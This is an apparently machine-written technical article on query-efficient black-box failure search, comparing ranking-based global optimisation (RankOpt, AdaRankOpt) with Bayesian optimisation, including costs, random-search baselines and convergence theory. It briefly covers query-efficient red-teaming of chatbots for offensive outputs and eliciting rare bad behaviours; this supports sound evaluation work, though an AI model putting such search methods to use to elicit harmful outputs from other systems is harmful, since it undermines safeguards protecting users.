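# Ranking-based search and Bayesian optimisation for finding a model's worst-case inputs with few queries

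## Looking for a rare failure with a limited number of queries

Black-box failure search means finding inputs that make a system fail when the tester can run the system but cannot look inside it. Aerospace and automotive engineers do this when they test autopilots in simulators, and AI evaluators do it when they test chatbots, coding agents and image classifiers through a paid interface. The evaluator sends an input and judges from the output how badly the model did.

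Two families of methods may shorten the search. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict the scores of untried inputs. Ranking-based global optimisation uses only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the differences between them.

### Scores, thresholds and budgets

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Under this definition, a large neural network can be a black box even to someone who has its weights.

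A query runs the model on one input x and scores the output. The score f(x) measures how badly the model did, with higher scores being worse. The evaluator fixes a threshold t in advance and counts an input as a failure when f(x) ≥ t. The query budget n is the number of queries the evaluator may make. For a collision-avoidance system, the score could rise as two aircraft pass closer together. For a chatbot, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier to rate the offensiveness of each reply from −1 to 1, and counts any rating above 0 as a failure.

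*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the search in its usual form, as a loop. After each query, the evaluator has a list of inputs and their scores. A search method is a rule for choosing the next input given that list, and the loop stops when the query budget runs out. Random search is the special case where the rule does not depend on the list and draws every input independently from a fixed distribution.

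### Why queries are scarce

Many modern models work in long chains of steps, and each step costs money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 costs for three frontier models working as agents. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, cost $715 to $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks, the cost per task ranged from $0.74 to $7.91 depending on the model.

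Scoring a model's output can add substantially to the cost of a query. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate a research paper. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of an attempt at one paper at about $400, plus $66 for a cheap model to grade it. A stronger grader would cost about $830, about twice as much as the attempt.

Testers can run out of time before they run out of money. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a robot-arm policy in a simulator that took about 83 seconds per run, even though the simulator was the less demanding stand-in. Tests on a physical robot can also break the robot.

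Sampling also adds noise, since a language model may refuse a prompt ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that one sampled answer shows the bad behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, and they found many prompts where it is below 1% but not zero. At exactly 1%, an evaluator needs to try the same prompt 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. These repeats use up queries that could have tested new inputs. According to Hugging Face, one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000.

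Some queries are cheap enough that an evaluator may have little use for a method that reduces their number. At a tenth of a cent for a short prompt, 30,000 queries cost $30.

### Three goals

An evaluator may want to find the single worst input, find many different failures, or estimate how often the model fails in use. People call all three failure search, but these goals lead to different choices of the next query, even from the same evidence.

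Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, work this out for the second and third of these, starting from what the evaluator values. With one query left, an evaluator who is collecting failures should use it on the input most likely to fail, while one who is estimating the share of failures should use it where the answer will most reduce their uncertainty about that share. The second evaluator would learn almost nothing from an input that is almost certain to fail, because their estimate already counts it.

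A small example adapted from the same work shows how the best order of queries depends on the goal. Two inputs are near-copies that either both fail, with probability 0.2, or both pass. A third input fails independently with probability 0.3. The evaluator has two queries. Trying the third input first and then one of the copies finds 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 failures on average. Trying a copy first, and then its twin if it fails or the third input if it passes, finds 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64. An evaluator who wants as many failures as possible should therefore start with a copy, even though it is less likely to fail than the third input. An evaluator who wants just one failure has a 44% chance of finding it with either order. Starting with a copy also has no advantage if failures on near-copies count as one.

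That last condition is the usual one in practice. Lee and colleagues and Parashar and colleagues both look for failures that are numerous and different from one another, and both reward variety when choosing the next input. Methods that only seek the highest score do badly at this. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods for falsification (the engineering term for searching for a single counterexample) tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

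If a search method steers towards failures and 60 of an evaluator's 100 queries produce them, that 60% doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Correcting for the steering requires other methods, such as splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Jones and colleagues avoid steering by drawing prompts at random. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability and extrapolate from the ten highest to the much larger number of prompts a model receives after release. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse cases. They also distinguish three measures of risk: the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, the share of prompts above some level, and the chance that at least one answer goes wrong across all prompts. A model can look safe on the first two and still fail on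 the third, because small probabilities add up over billions of queries.

Standard Bayesian optimisation and ranking-based global optimisation both aim at the single worst input, and that is where a comparison between them is cleanest.

### When crossing the threshold is enough

An evaluator often doesn't need the worst possible input. A safety requirement rules out some bad event, so one counterexample is enough to show a violation, as Corso and colleagues point out. A developer who wants to reproduce a bug needs an example of it. For purposes like these, any input with f(x) ≥ t will do. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) studies the same situation in engineering design, where the search may stop at any solution that is good enough. The inputs that score at least t form a level set, which is a far bigger target than the worst input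 alone.

The exact maximum matters when the evaluator wants to compare two models by their worst behaviour, or to know how much damage a failure could do. But the highest score found in n queries is only a lower bound on that maximum. Any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about how f behaves on inputs the evaluator has not queried.

The highest score can also be misleading, because when scores are noisy, the top one out of hundreds is partly luck. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Where World Models Break*, which searches for bad predictions by world models (models that predict how an environment will respond to actions). They rerun the inputs they select on fresh random seeds and test neighbouring inputs too. Kinnunen and colleagues look for the input they can alter the most before its score drops below the threshold, which may be far from the global maximum.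 This seems like the right approach for evaluating language models, because a prompt that still fails after any rewording is a better find than one that scores slightly higher but stops failing after a trivial edit.

### The baseline: random search

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input is a failure. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

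1 − (1 − p)^n.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, calculate how many draws an evaluator needs to hit a failure with probability at least 1 − γ. If each draw hits with probability p, the number is n = ln γ / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For small p this is close to −ln γ / p, or about 3/p at 95% confidence.

| Share of inputs that fail | Chance of a hit in 500 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
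|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 3 million |

In the third row, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and an evaluator with 500 queries will find no failure nineteen times out of twenty. A 95% chance of finding one takes 29,956 queries, which would cost about $55,000 at $1.84 a run, the average on the leaderboard above. Run one after another at 83 seconds each, they would take 29 days. By the same formula, 500 random queries without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.6%.

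A major advantage of random search is that its formula depends only on p, not on the shape of f, so it holds for any score. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a survey of optimisation without gradients, notes that random-search methods typically make few assumptions about the function.

But p depends on the distribution from which the evaluator draws as well as on the model. A prompt generator that produces failures ten times as often cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of ten, before any learning starts. A bad choice of distribution can do as much harm, especially when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1 and a failure is anything within 0.1 of some interior point. Then 14 uniform draws give a 95% chance of a hit. With ten such numbers per input and the same distance of 0.1, the target fills about 2.5 ten-billionths of the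 space, and the evaluator needs some 12 billion draws. Noonan and Zhigljavsky show that even this estimate is too low, because in ten or more dimensions the target region usually extends past the edge of the space, so the part inside is smaller than the calculation assumes.

Any method that learns from its queries has to beat random search, and sometimes one does. In the world-model experiments of Shi, Liang and colleagues, random search found an input that crossed a fixed threshold in 10.9% of runs that tried 64 inputs from a list of 12,016. A standard form of Bayesian optimisation did so in 40.6% of runs, and a variant adapted to the structure of the inputs in 54.7%. The random-search result implies that roughly 22 of the 12,016 inputs were failures. Random search would therefore have needed about 290 inputs to match the 40.6% and about 440 to match the 54.7%, which is between four and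 seven times as many. These estimates are rough because the 10.9% comes from only 7 of 64 runs. Each input also took eight rollouts to score, so trying 64 inputs required 512 rollouts of the model.

### What makes a score learnable

A saving like that is possible only if the scores of past inputs carry information about the scores of new ones. If we shuffled all 12,016 scores in the list at random, no rule for choosing the next input could do better than picking an untried one blindly. Every method that beats random search assumes some regularity, meaning a limit on how the score can vary from input to input.

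The main kinds are easiest to see in a plot of the score against a single input that ranges from 0 to 1.

When a score changes smoothly with the dial setting, known scores help predict untested ones. If the settings 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give scores of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55, a sensible person tries a higher setting and expects about 0.65 at 0.4. Bayesian optimisation commonly makes this kind of guess with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

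A weaker assumption, which still permits firm conclusions, is that the score's slope is bounded. Such a function, which mathematicians call Lipschitz, may have corners and zigzags, but its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the slope never exceeds 10, and the setting 0.30 scores 0.2. The score has to rise by 0.7 to reach the threshold, which takes a distance of at least 0.07, so the evaluator can rule out everything between 0.23 and 0.37 after one query. If every query scored 0.2, the evaluator could rule out the dial's whole range with eight queries. But with ten dials, and with distance measured along whichever dial differs most, the same argument needs eight to the power of ten queries, about a billion.

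Both kinds of reasoning fail when the score has jumps, since it can go from 0.2 at one setting to 0.95 at the next. The score is also often flat between jumps, and a flat stretch gives no hint of which way to go. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) gives an example where one output is a gear that takes only the values 1 to 4. The score stays constant over large regions of the input space, and optimisers that rely on it perform badly. A language model's score has the same problem when the grader answers only pass or fail.

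The hardest failure to find is an isolated spike, where a single setting fails and all the settings around it look harmless. Testing nearby settings doesn't help locate it, so the evaluator can find it only by luck or by testing every setting.

Researchers in global optimisation have spent decades weakening these requirements. According to Malherbe and Vayatis (2016), in *A Ranking Approach to Global Optimization*, the field first assumed bounded slopes everywhere and later assumed smoothness only near the best point. Their own proposal drops the smoothness assumption. They argue that however sharply a function varies, most of the information needed to find its maximum may be in how its inputs rank by score.

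The gentle hill shows why this is plausible. If we add 100 to every score above 0.5, the plot now has two cliffs. No useful bound on the slope holds, and a method that extrapolates from 0.40 to the next setting will be off by 100. But every pair of inputs still compares exactly as it did before, so a method that learns only the order would be unaffected.

Ranking can help only when scores vary erratically in size but their order follows a regular pattern across inputs. A spike is as isolated in the ranking as it was in the scores, so the argument of Malherbe and Vayatis needs a condition that excludes spikes at the maximum. Flat stretches become ties, and scores with no pattern across inputs have ranks with no pattern either. The case for ranking therefore depends on whether real models' scores have such an order, and whether an evaluator can learn it from a few hundred queries when the scores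 themselves are too irregular to predict.

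## Global optimisation by learning a ranking

Malherbe and Vayatis, with Emile Contal, published a method in 2016, revised in 2017, that chooses each query using only the order of the scores so far. The search starts with a set of possible orderings of all inputs and rules out every ordering that contradicts a comparison already made. It then queries an input only if at least one remaining ordering ranks it as at least as bad for the model as the worst input found. The basic version is called RankOpt, and a second version, AdaRankOpt, is for the more usual case where nobody knows in advance which orderings to consider.

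Both versions treat an input as a point with d numerical coordinates inside a bounded convex region, such as a cube. They also assume that querying the same input twice gives the same score, which often isn't true of language models.

### The ranking rule

The ranking rule of a score f compares any two inputs x and x′. It equals +1 if f(x) > f(x′), 0 if the scores are equal, and −1 if f(x) < f(x′). An evaluator who knew the whole rule could find the worst input without knowing any of the scores.

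Many functions can have the same ranking rule. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that f has the same ranking rule as a continuous function h exactly when h = ψ(f) for some strictly increasing function ψ. Such a ψ, called a monotone transformation, rescales the scores but keeps their order. It may have jumps, so f can be discontinuous even though h is continuous.

A strictly increasing function preserves the order of scores, which proves one direction. For the other, we define ψ on the scores that occur by ψ(f(x)) = h(x). This is well defined because inputs that tie under f also tie under h, and ψ is strictly increasing because an input with a higher score under f also has a higher value under h.

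Their example is f(x) = 1 − 1/|ln x| for x between 0 and 1/2, with f(0) = 1. The score rises as x shrinks, from 0.57 at x = 0.1 to 0.86 at x = 0.001 and 0.96 at one ten-billionth, and reaches its maximum at 0. The slope is unbounded near 0, so methods that assume a bounded slope don't apply. Yet f ranks the inputs exactly as the straight line −x does, since a smaller x always scores higher.

The same example shows that failures can be rare even when the ordering is simple. If the threshold is 0.95, only inputs below about two billionths count as failures. A search that has learned "smaller is worse" can move in the right direction, but it must still make the input much smaller before it finds a failure.

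### Ranking structures

No evaluator can learn an arbitrary ordering from a few hundred scores, so the search needs a ranking structure, which is a set of candidate ranking rules. The broadest structure that Malherbe and Vayatis use contains the rules given by all continuous functions. A much narrower one contains the rules given by all polynomials up to degree k. With a single coordinate x and k = 1, the only non-trivial rules are that higher x is worse and that lower x is worse.

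The relevant degree is that of the simplest polynomial with the same ordering. For example, (x² − 3x + 1)⁹ has degree 18, but taking a ninth power preserves order, so it has the same ranking rule as the quadratic x² − 3x + 1.

They also define convex ranking rules, which restrict the shape of the level sets. Under a convex rule of degree k, the inputs that score above any given input form at most k convex pieces. With one coordinate and k = 1, this allows any score with a single peak, however lopsided.

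The choice of structure does the work that a smoothness assumption does in other methods. It can be just as wrong.

### RankOpt

RankOpt needs a ranking structure from the evaluator and then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw an input uniformly at random from the whole space and query it.
2. Draw another input at random as a candidate, without running the model on it.
3. Check whether any surviving rule places the candidate at or above the best input so far, where "best" means highest-scoring. If one does, query the candidate. Otherwise discard it and draw another.
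4. After each query, strike out every rule that gets any comparison between queried inputs wrong.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the query budget runs out, and return the highest-scoring input.

Discarded candidates use computation but no queries. Discarding them is safe if the true ranking rule is in the structure, because the true rule agrees with every comparison and so always survives. If all surviving rules place a candidate below the best input, the true rule does too, so the candidate could not have been a new worst case.

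The candidates that pass the check form the sampling area. This area always contains every input that scores at least as high as the best one found, and Malherbe and Vayatis point out that no smaller region is certain to do so. For each input in the area, at least one surviving rule ranks it as bad as anything seen so far.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and the structure contains only linear rules. The first two queries, at 0.2 and 0.5, give rising scores. The only rule consistent with them is "higher is worse", so the sampling area runs from 0.5 to 1. Each later query is drawn at random between the best input so far and 1, which halves the remaining distance on average. After 20 such queries, the distance averages about a millionth of its starting value. Random search with the same 22 queries would end up about 0.04 from the maximum on average.

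### AdaRankOpt

In practice an evaluator doesn't know whether the true ordering is linear, quadratic or more complex. AdaRankOpt therefore uses a sequence of structures, each containing the one before, such as polynomial rules of degree 1, 2 and 3. It works with the simplest structure that has a rule consistent with every comparison, and moves to the next when no such rule is left. This follows structural risk minimisation, the machine learning principle of choosing the simplest class of models that can explain the data.

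AdaRankOpt also ignores everything it has learned from time to time. Before each query after the first, it makes a random choice. With probability p it draws an input from the whole space and queries it unconditionally, which is called exploration. With probability 1 − p it draws from the sampling area, as RankOpt would. Malherbe and Vayatis set p to 1/10 in their experiments. (This p is unrelated to the share of failing inputs, which is written q from here on.)

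Suppose the third query in the example is at 0.8 and its score falls between the other two. The order from lowest to highest is now 0.2, 0.8, 0.5. No linear rule produces this order, so the search moves to quadratic rules.

A quadratic that curves upwards can't fit either, because its highest value on any interval is at one of the ends, and here the middle input scores highest. That leaves quadratics with a peak at some point m. These are symmetric, so they rank inputs by how close they are to m. Since 0.5 scores above 0.8, m must be below their midpoint, 0.65. Since 0.8 scores above 0.2, m must also be above 0.5. The inputs that rank at least as high as 0.5 run from 0.5 to its mirror image, 2m − 0.5. This can be anywhere up to 0.8, so the sampling area is roughly 0.5 to 0.8, or 30% of the original range.

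With convex rules that have a single peak, the same three scores allow the peak to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a range twice as wide. The narrower range comes entirely from assuming that the two sides of the peak mirror each other.

That assumption can mislead the search if the real score is lopsided. Suppose the score rises steeply to a peak at 0.3 and then falls slowly, so that every input between 0.25 and 0.5 scores above the one at 0.5. The first three scores can still be as above, and a quadratic still fits them. The next query from the sampling area might be at 0.6, which scores lower than the input at 0.5 because the score is already falling there. A quadratic with its peak just above 0.5 fits this as well, so the sampling area shrinks to the range from 0.5 to 0.6. A query at 0.55 shrinks it again. Further queries get closer and closer to 0.5 and remain consistent with the quadratic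 rules, so the search misses the real peak at 0.3.

AdaRankOpt stops being stuck only if it explores, which it does by drawing a point at random once in ten queries. A random draw lands between 0.25 and 0.5 one time in four, so AdaRankOpt takes about 40 queries on average to land there, compared with 4 for random search.

A search must do some exploration to work on every function with a bounded slope. In *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025) prove that a search converges to the maximum of every such function exactly when its queries eventually come close to every point of the space. The computer program Lean has checked the proof. A search that permanently rules out a region can therefore be relied on to find the maximum only if its assumptions about the function are true.

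### Testing all the rules at once

For every candidate, RankOpt must check whether any rule in an infinite set fits the data. One reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the method, thought this search looked intractable. For polynomial rules, a shortcut does this check without listing the rules that fit.

The first step is to turn each input into a list of features, one for each term of the polynomial except the constant. For a quadratic in one coordinate, the features of x are x and x². The next step is to sort the queried inputs from lowest score to highest and subtract each input's features from those of the next one up. A polynomial that ranks these inputs correctly exists exactly when some set of coefficients gives each difference a positive weighted sum, because the polynomial must rise at each step.

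Such coefficients exist exactly when no weighted average of the differences is zero. If an average were zero, the polynomial's rises would also average to zero, which can't happen when all of them are positive. Malherbe and Vayatis show the converse, that the coefficients exist if no average is zero. Looking for a weighted average equal to zero is a linear program, which the simplex algorithm can solve.

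In the running example, the order is 0.2, 0.8, 0.5. For linear rules, the differences are 0.6 and −0.3. One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is zero, so no linear rule fits. For quadratic rules, the differences are (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.3, −0.39). Only these same weights cancel the first coordinate, and they leave −0.06 in the second, so no weighted average is zero and some quadratic rule fits.

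To test a candidate, the search assumes the candidate scored higher than the best input and runs the same check. A candidate at 0.9 adds the difference (0.4, 0.56). Mixing the three differences in the proportions 2 : 16 : 9 gives zero, so no quadratic can rank 0.9 highest and the search discards it. A candidate at 0.7 adds (0.2, 0.24), and then no mix of the three differences gives zero, so the search queries 0.7.

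One check takes about 0.05 seconds on a single laptop core, according to the author response to the ICML reviewers. The number of checks per query is less predictable. If the sampling area is one ten-thousandth of the space, the search needs to check 10,000 candidates on average to find one inside it, which takes about eight minutes. If the area is one millionth of the space, it takes about 14 hours. So the computation gets slower as the search becomes more successful. Eight minutes of computation per query is acceptable when a query costs $400, but makes the method impractical when a query costs a tenth of a cent.

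Extra coordinates cause a more serious problem. A polynomial of degree k in d coordinates has (k + d choose d) − 1 features. With ten coordinates, linear rules have 10 features, quadratic rules 65 and cubic rules 285. As long as there are no more differences than features, some polynomial of that degree can rank almost any set of inputs in any order. Every candidate then passes the check, so each query is a random draw.

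With ten coordinates, AdaRankOpt therefore searches at random for its first 11 queries. If the linear rules then fail, the quadratic rules can't exclude anything until the evaluator has made 66 queries. With 500 coordinates or more, which is common for numerical representations of text, even linear rules can't exclude anything within a budget of 500 queries.

Similarly, LIPO, a related method that uses a limit on the function's slope to discard candidates, quickly turns into random search as the number of dimensions rises. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues prove this for LIPO and its variants in *LIPO+*.

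### Two conditions on the score

The theory behind both algorithms rests on two conditions.

The first condition concerns whether a search can find the maximum at all. For any margin ε > 0, the inputs that score within ε of the maximum must occupy a positive volume, which excludes an isolated spike at the maximum. This volume may be tiny, as it is for the function 1 − 1/|ln x|, which still meets the condition.

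This condition alone ensures that AdaRankOpt converges to the maximum as the number of queries grows, even with a badly chosen sequence of structures. The proof relies only on the exploration queries. If a share q of the space scores within ε of the maximum, the chance that all n queries miss that share is at most (1 − pq)^n, compared with (1 − q)^n for random search. With p = 1/10, an evaluator who can't vouch for the ranking structure therefore needs about ten times as many queries as random search to get the same guarantee.

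The second condition says that level sets close in on a single maximum, x\*, at a reasonable rate. Take all inputs with some given score. Let a be the distance from x\* to the nearest of them and b the distance to the farthest. The condition requires that

b ≤ c · a^(1/(1+α))

for some constants c > 0 and α ≥ 0, whatever the score.

When α = 0, the farthest input on a contour is at most c times as far from the maximum as the nearest, so the contours are round or moderately stretched. Larger values of α allow contours that become thinner relative to their length as they approach the maximum. Malherbe and Vayatis give −x₁⁴ − 1.4x₂² as an example with α = 1. Its contour at a score of −0.0001 extends 0.1 in the first coordinate but only about 0.0085 in the second.

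A monotone transformation leaves the contours unchanged, so it doesn't affect this condition. But the condition requires a unique maximum, and a pass/fail grader violates this requirement because all failures tie for the top score.

### What the theorems guarantee

The most useful result for an evaluator is that, if the true ranking rule is in the structure, RankOpt is at least as likely to reach any given threshold within n queries as random search with n independent draws. This is because every input above the threshold stays in the sampling area until the search reaches the threshold. The area is no larger than the whole space, so a draw from it is at least as likely to hit one of those inputs as a draw from the whole space.

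The guarantee holds only if the chosen structure is right. RankOpt has no exploration queries, so with the wrong structure it can permanently discard the worst inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover AdaRankOpt, which may make many queries in the wrong place before its structure is rich enough, as in the lopsided example.

When the second condition holds as well, there is a bound on how far RankOpt ends up from the maximum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most

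C · (ln(1/δ) / n)^(1/(d(1+α)²)),

where C depends on the size of the space, on c and on α. The bound shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With α = 0 and d = 10, the exponent is 1/10, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many queries. With α = 1 the exponent is 1/40, and halving takes about a trillion times as many.

The bound can be useless for realistic numbers of queries. For a score with spherical contours on a ten-dimensional unit cube, the bound at 95% confidence is 1.9 after 500 queries. Every point in the cube is within 1.6 of the centre, so an evaluator could do better than the bound by choosing the centre without making any queries.

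It also bounds the distance to the maximiser, which limits the score only loosely. For 1 − 1/|ln x|, an input within a millionth of the maximiser can score only 0.93, compared with a maximum of 1.

More importantly, the bound doesn't show that learning a ranking helps, though RankOpt may well do much better than its bound. The proof uses the result that RankOpt is never worse than random search, then bounds how close n random draws come to the maximum. This calculation doesn't depend on which candidates RankOpt discards, so random search satisfies the same bound, with the same constant, under the same condition on the contours. The rate reflects how slowly random points fill a d-dimensional space.

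AdaRankOpt has a similar bound once it has found the right structure, together with a limit on how long that takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most

(10/p) · (V + ln(2/δ)) / L²

queries. Here L is the smallest share of random pairs that any rule in the last too-simple structure puts in the wrong order, and V measures how rich that structure is. If the too-simple rules can get all but 10% of pairs right, then with p = 1/10 and 95% confidence the limit is almost 37,000 queries, even with V set to zero. This is a worst case, and the search on [0, 1] needed only three queries to leave the linear rules behind. But an evaluator with a few hundred queries can't rely on the theorem to say that AdaRankOpt will have found the right structure in time.

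### Pure adaptive search

Malherbe and Vayatis prove that RankOpt's chance of reaching any given score within n queries is at most that of pure adaptive search. Pure adaptive search draws its first input from the whole space and each later one uniformly from the inputs that score higher than the one before, so every query improves on the last. The method is idealised because it requires knowing where the better inputs are.

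Each step of pure adaptive search keeps a random fraction of the remaining volume, and the natural logarithm of that volume falls by 1 per query on average. For a continuous score without flat stretches, the expected number of queries to reach a region that fills a fraction q of the space is 1 + ln(1/q), compared with 1/q for random search.

| Share of inputs that fail | Random search, average queries | Pure adaptive search, average queries |
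|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

The number of dimensions d also matters far less than in a grid search, where the number of points grows exponentially with d. *Implementing pure adaptive search for global optimization using Markov chain sampling* (Reaume, Romeijn and Smith, 1999) gives a bound that is linear in d. If the slope of the score never exceeds κ and the space has diameter Δ, pure adaptive search comes within ε of the best score after at most 1 + d · ln(κΔ/ε) queries on average. For the ten-dimensional cube above, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 59 queries. *Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization* extends the result to discrete inputs. When each of d coordinates can take k values, the expected number of steps to the maximum is also linear in d.

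However, nobody can run pure adaptive search on an unknown model. Reaume and colleagues describe it as mostly of theoretical interest because it is so hard to sample uniformly from the improving region. An evaluator who could do that would already know most of what the search is meant to find. RankOpt can be seen as an attempt to approximate this region with the surviving rules, and how much it gains depends on how good the approximation is.

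The comparison also limits how fast RankOpt can approach the maximum. With α = 0, its distance from the maximum can't shrink much faster than e^(−n/d). In ten dimensions, a search at that rate would halve the distance with about seven more queries, while the upper bound only guarantees halving it once the total number of queries has grown 1,024-fold. RankOpt's actual speed can fall anywhere between these two rates. With one coordinate and a linear ordering, it reaches the faster rate, because after two queries the sampling area is exactly the set of inputs that score at least as high as the best one found. Malherbe and Vayatis leave open which other functions allow exponential progress.

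Part of the gap may be due to how RankOpt picks its queries. It treats every candidate in the sampling area alike, whether nearly all surviving rules favour it or only one does. *GLOBE* (Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis, 2026), which presents a software library of 14 optimisers including AdaRankOpt, groups RankOpt with other methods that use past scores to mark out a region and then sample from it at random. An ICML reviewer of the RankOpt paper asked whether the search could choose its queries more strategically. The authors replied that a more aggressive strategy, such as a Bayesian one, would probably work better in practice, but that they had kept to random sampling because the theory is easier to work out.

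## Bayesian optimisation by modelling the scores

RankOpt draws its next query at random from all the candidates that could still be the worst input. Bayesian optimisation instead predicts how high each candidate will score and how far off that prediction may be, and uses both to choose the most promising candidate to query. It therefore needs the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

The method is a loop, which Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OPBO*, write out in roughly these steps:

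1. Query a few inputs to get started, usually random or evenly spread ones.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the score of any input, to all the scores so far.
3. Use an acquisition function to turn the surrogate's predictions into a single number for each candidate, and query the candidate with the highest number.
4. Add the new score to the data and return to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

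### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores as random variables that follow a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel says how strongly the scores of any two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ should have nearly the same score, and inputs several length scales apart tell us almost nothing about each other.

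Suppose the evaluator has queried n inputs and received the scores y. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the standard formulas for the predicted score μ(x) and its variance s²(x) at an untried input x. If the average score is zero, they are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the queried inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each queried input, σ² is the variance of the noise in a score, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores, with more weight on the scores of inputs similar to x.

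With one noiseless query and scores rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the formulas reduce to μ = k·y and s² = 1 − k². If the length scale is 0.2 and the query scored 1, the predicted score at a distance of 0.1 is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 0.2, the predicted score is 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 0.6, the prediction is about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, the same as before the query.

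Bayesian optimisation can easily account for noise in the scores. If the noise has the same variance as the scores themselves, a single score of 1 moves the prediction at that input only to 0.5, and a second moves it to 0.67. This makes the method better suited than RankOpt to language models, whose answers vary from one sample to the next.

The formula for s² doesn't contain the scores y, so the uncertainty depends only on where the evaluator has queried. A surprising score doesn't increase the uncertainty unless the evaluator also re-estimates the kernel's parameters.

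The kernel also determines how smooth the predicted scores are. Functions drawn from a squared-exponential Gaussian process have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption. In the Matérn family of kernels, a parameter ν sets the smoothness. Smaller values allow rougher functions, and many practitioners use ν = 5/2. Most software also fits a separate length scale for each coordinate, so the model can account for some coordinates mattering more than others.

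### Choosing the next query

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a query would beat the best score so far, counting a query that fails to beat it as zero. If the best score is f⁺ and z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/s(x), then

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z),

where Φ and φ are the distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. The main alternative is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + √β · s(x), which ranks candidates by an optimistic guess at their score. A larger β puts more weight on uncertainty.

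Suppose the best score so far is 0.8. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and candidate B has a predicted score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| Chance of beating 0.8 | 16% | 16% | tie |
| Expected improvement | 0.008 | 0.025 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, √β = 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | B |
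| Chance of reaching 0.9 | 2.3% | 9.1% | B |

Both candidates' predicted scores are one standard deviation below the best score, so they are equally likely to beat it. But if B does beat it, the margin will probably be larger, so B's expected improvement is three times as large. The search therefore queries B, even though its predicted score is lower.

The last row is the one that matters to an evaluator who has set a failure threshold of 0.9 and wants a single failure. If the threshold were 0.75 and the evaluator wanted as many failures as possible, A would be the better choice, because its chance of failing is 31% and B's is 20%.

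Expected improvement is the best possible rule for choosing the last query. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, notes that it is suboptimal for earlier queries because it ignores how their results could inform later choices. Bull also notes that planning several queries ahead takes far more computation, and that expected improvement performs well.

### What the convergence results cover

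Every kernel has a set of functions, called its reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, that are as smooth as the predictions it can produce. Each function in this set has a norm, which is larger the more the function varies. Most of the theory of Bayesian optimisation concerns scores that belong to this set.

Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, prove that for any such score the queries eventually come close to every point of the space, so the search finds the maximum. They prove the same, with probability 1, for scores drawn at random from the Gaussian process itself, which are rougher. As queries accumulate, the highest expected improvement drops arbitrarily close to zero. In a region the search has never visited, the uncertainty stays above some positive level, and so does the expected improvement. That region therefore eventually has the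 highest expected improvement, and the search queries it.

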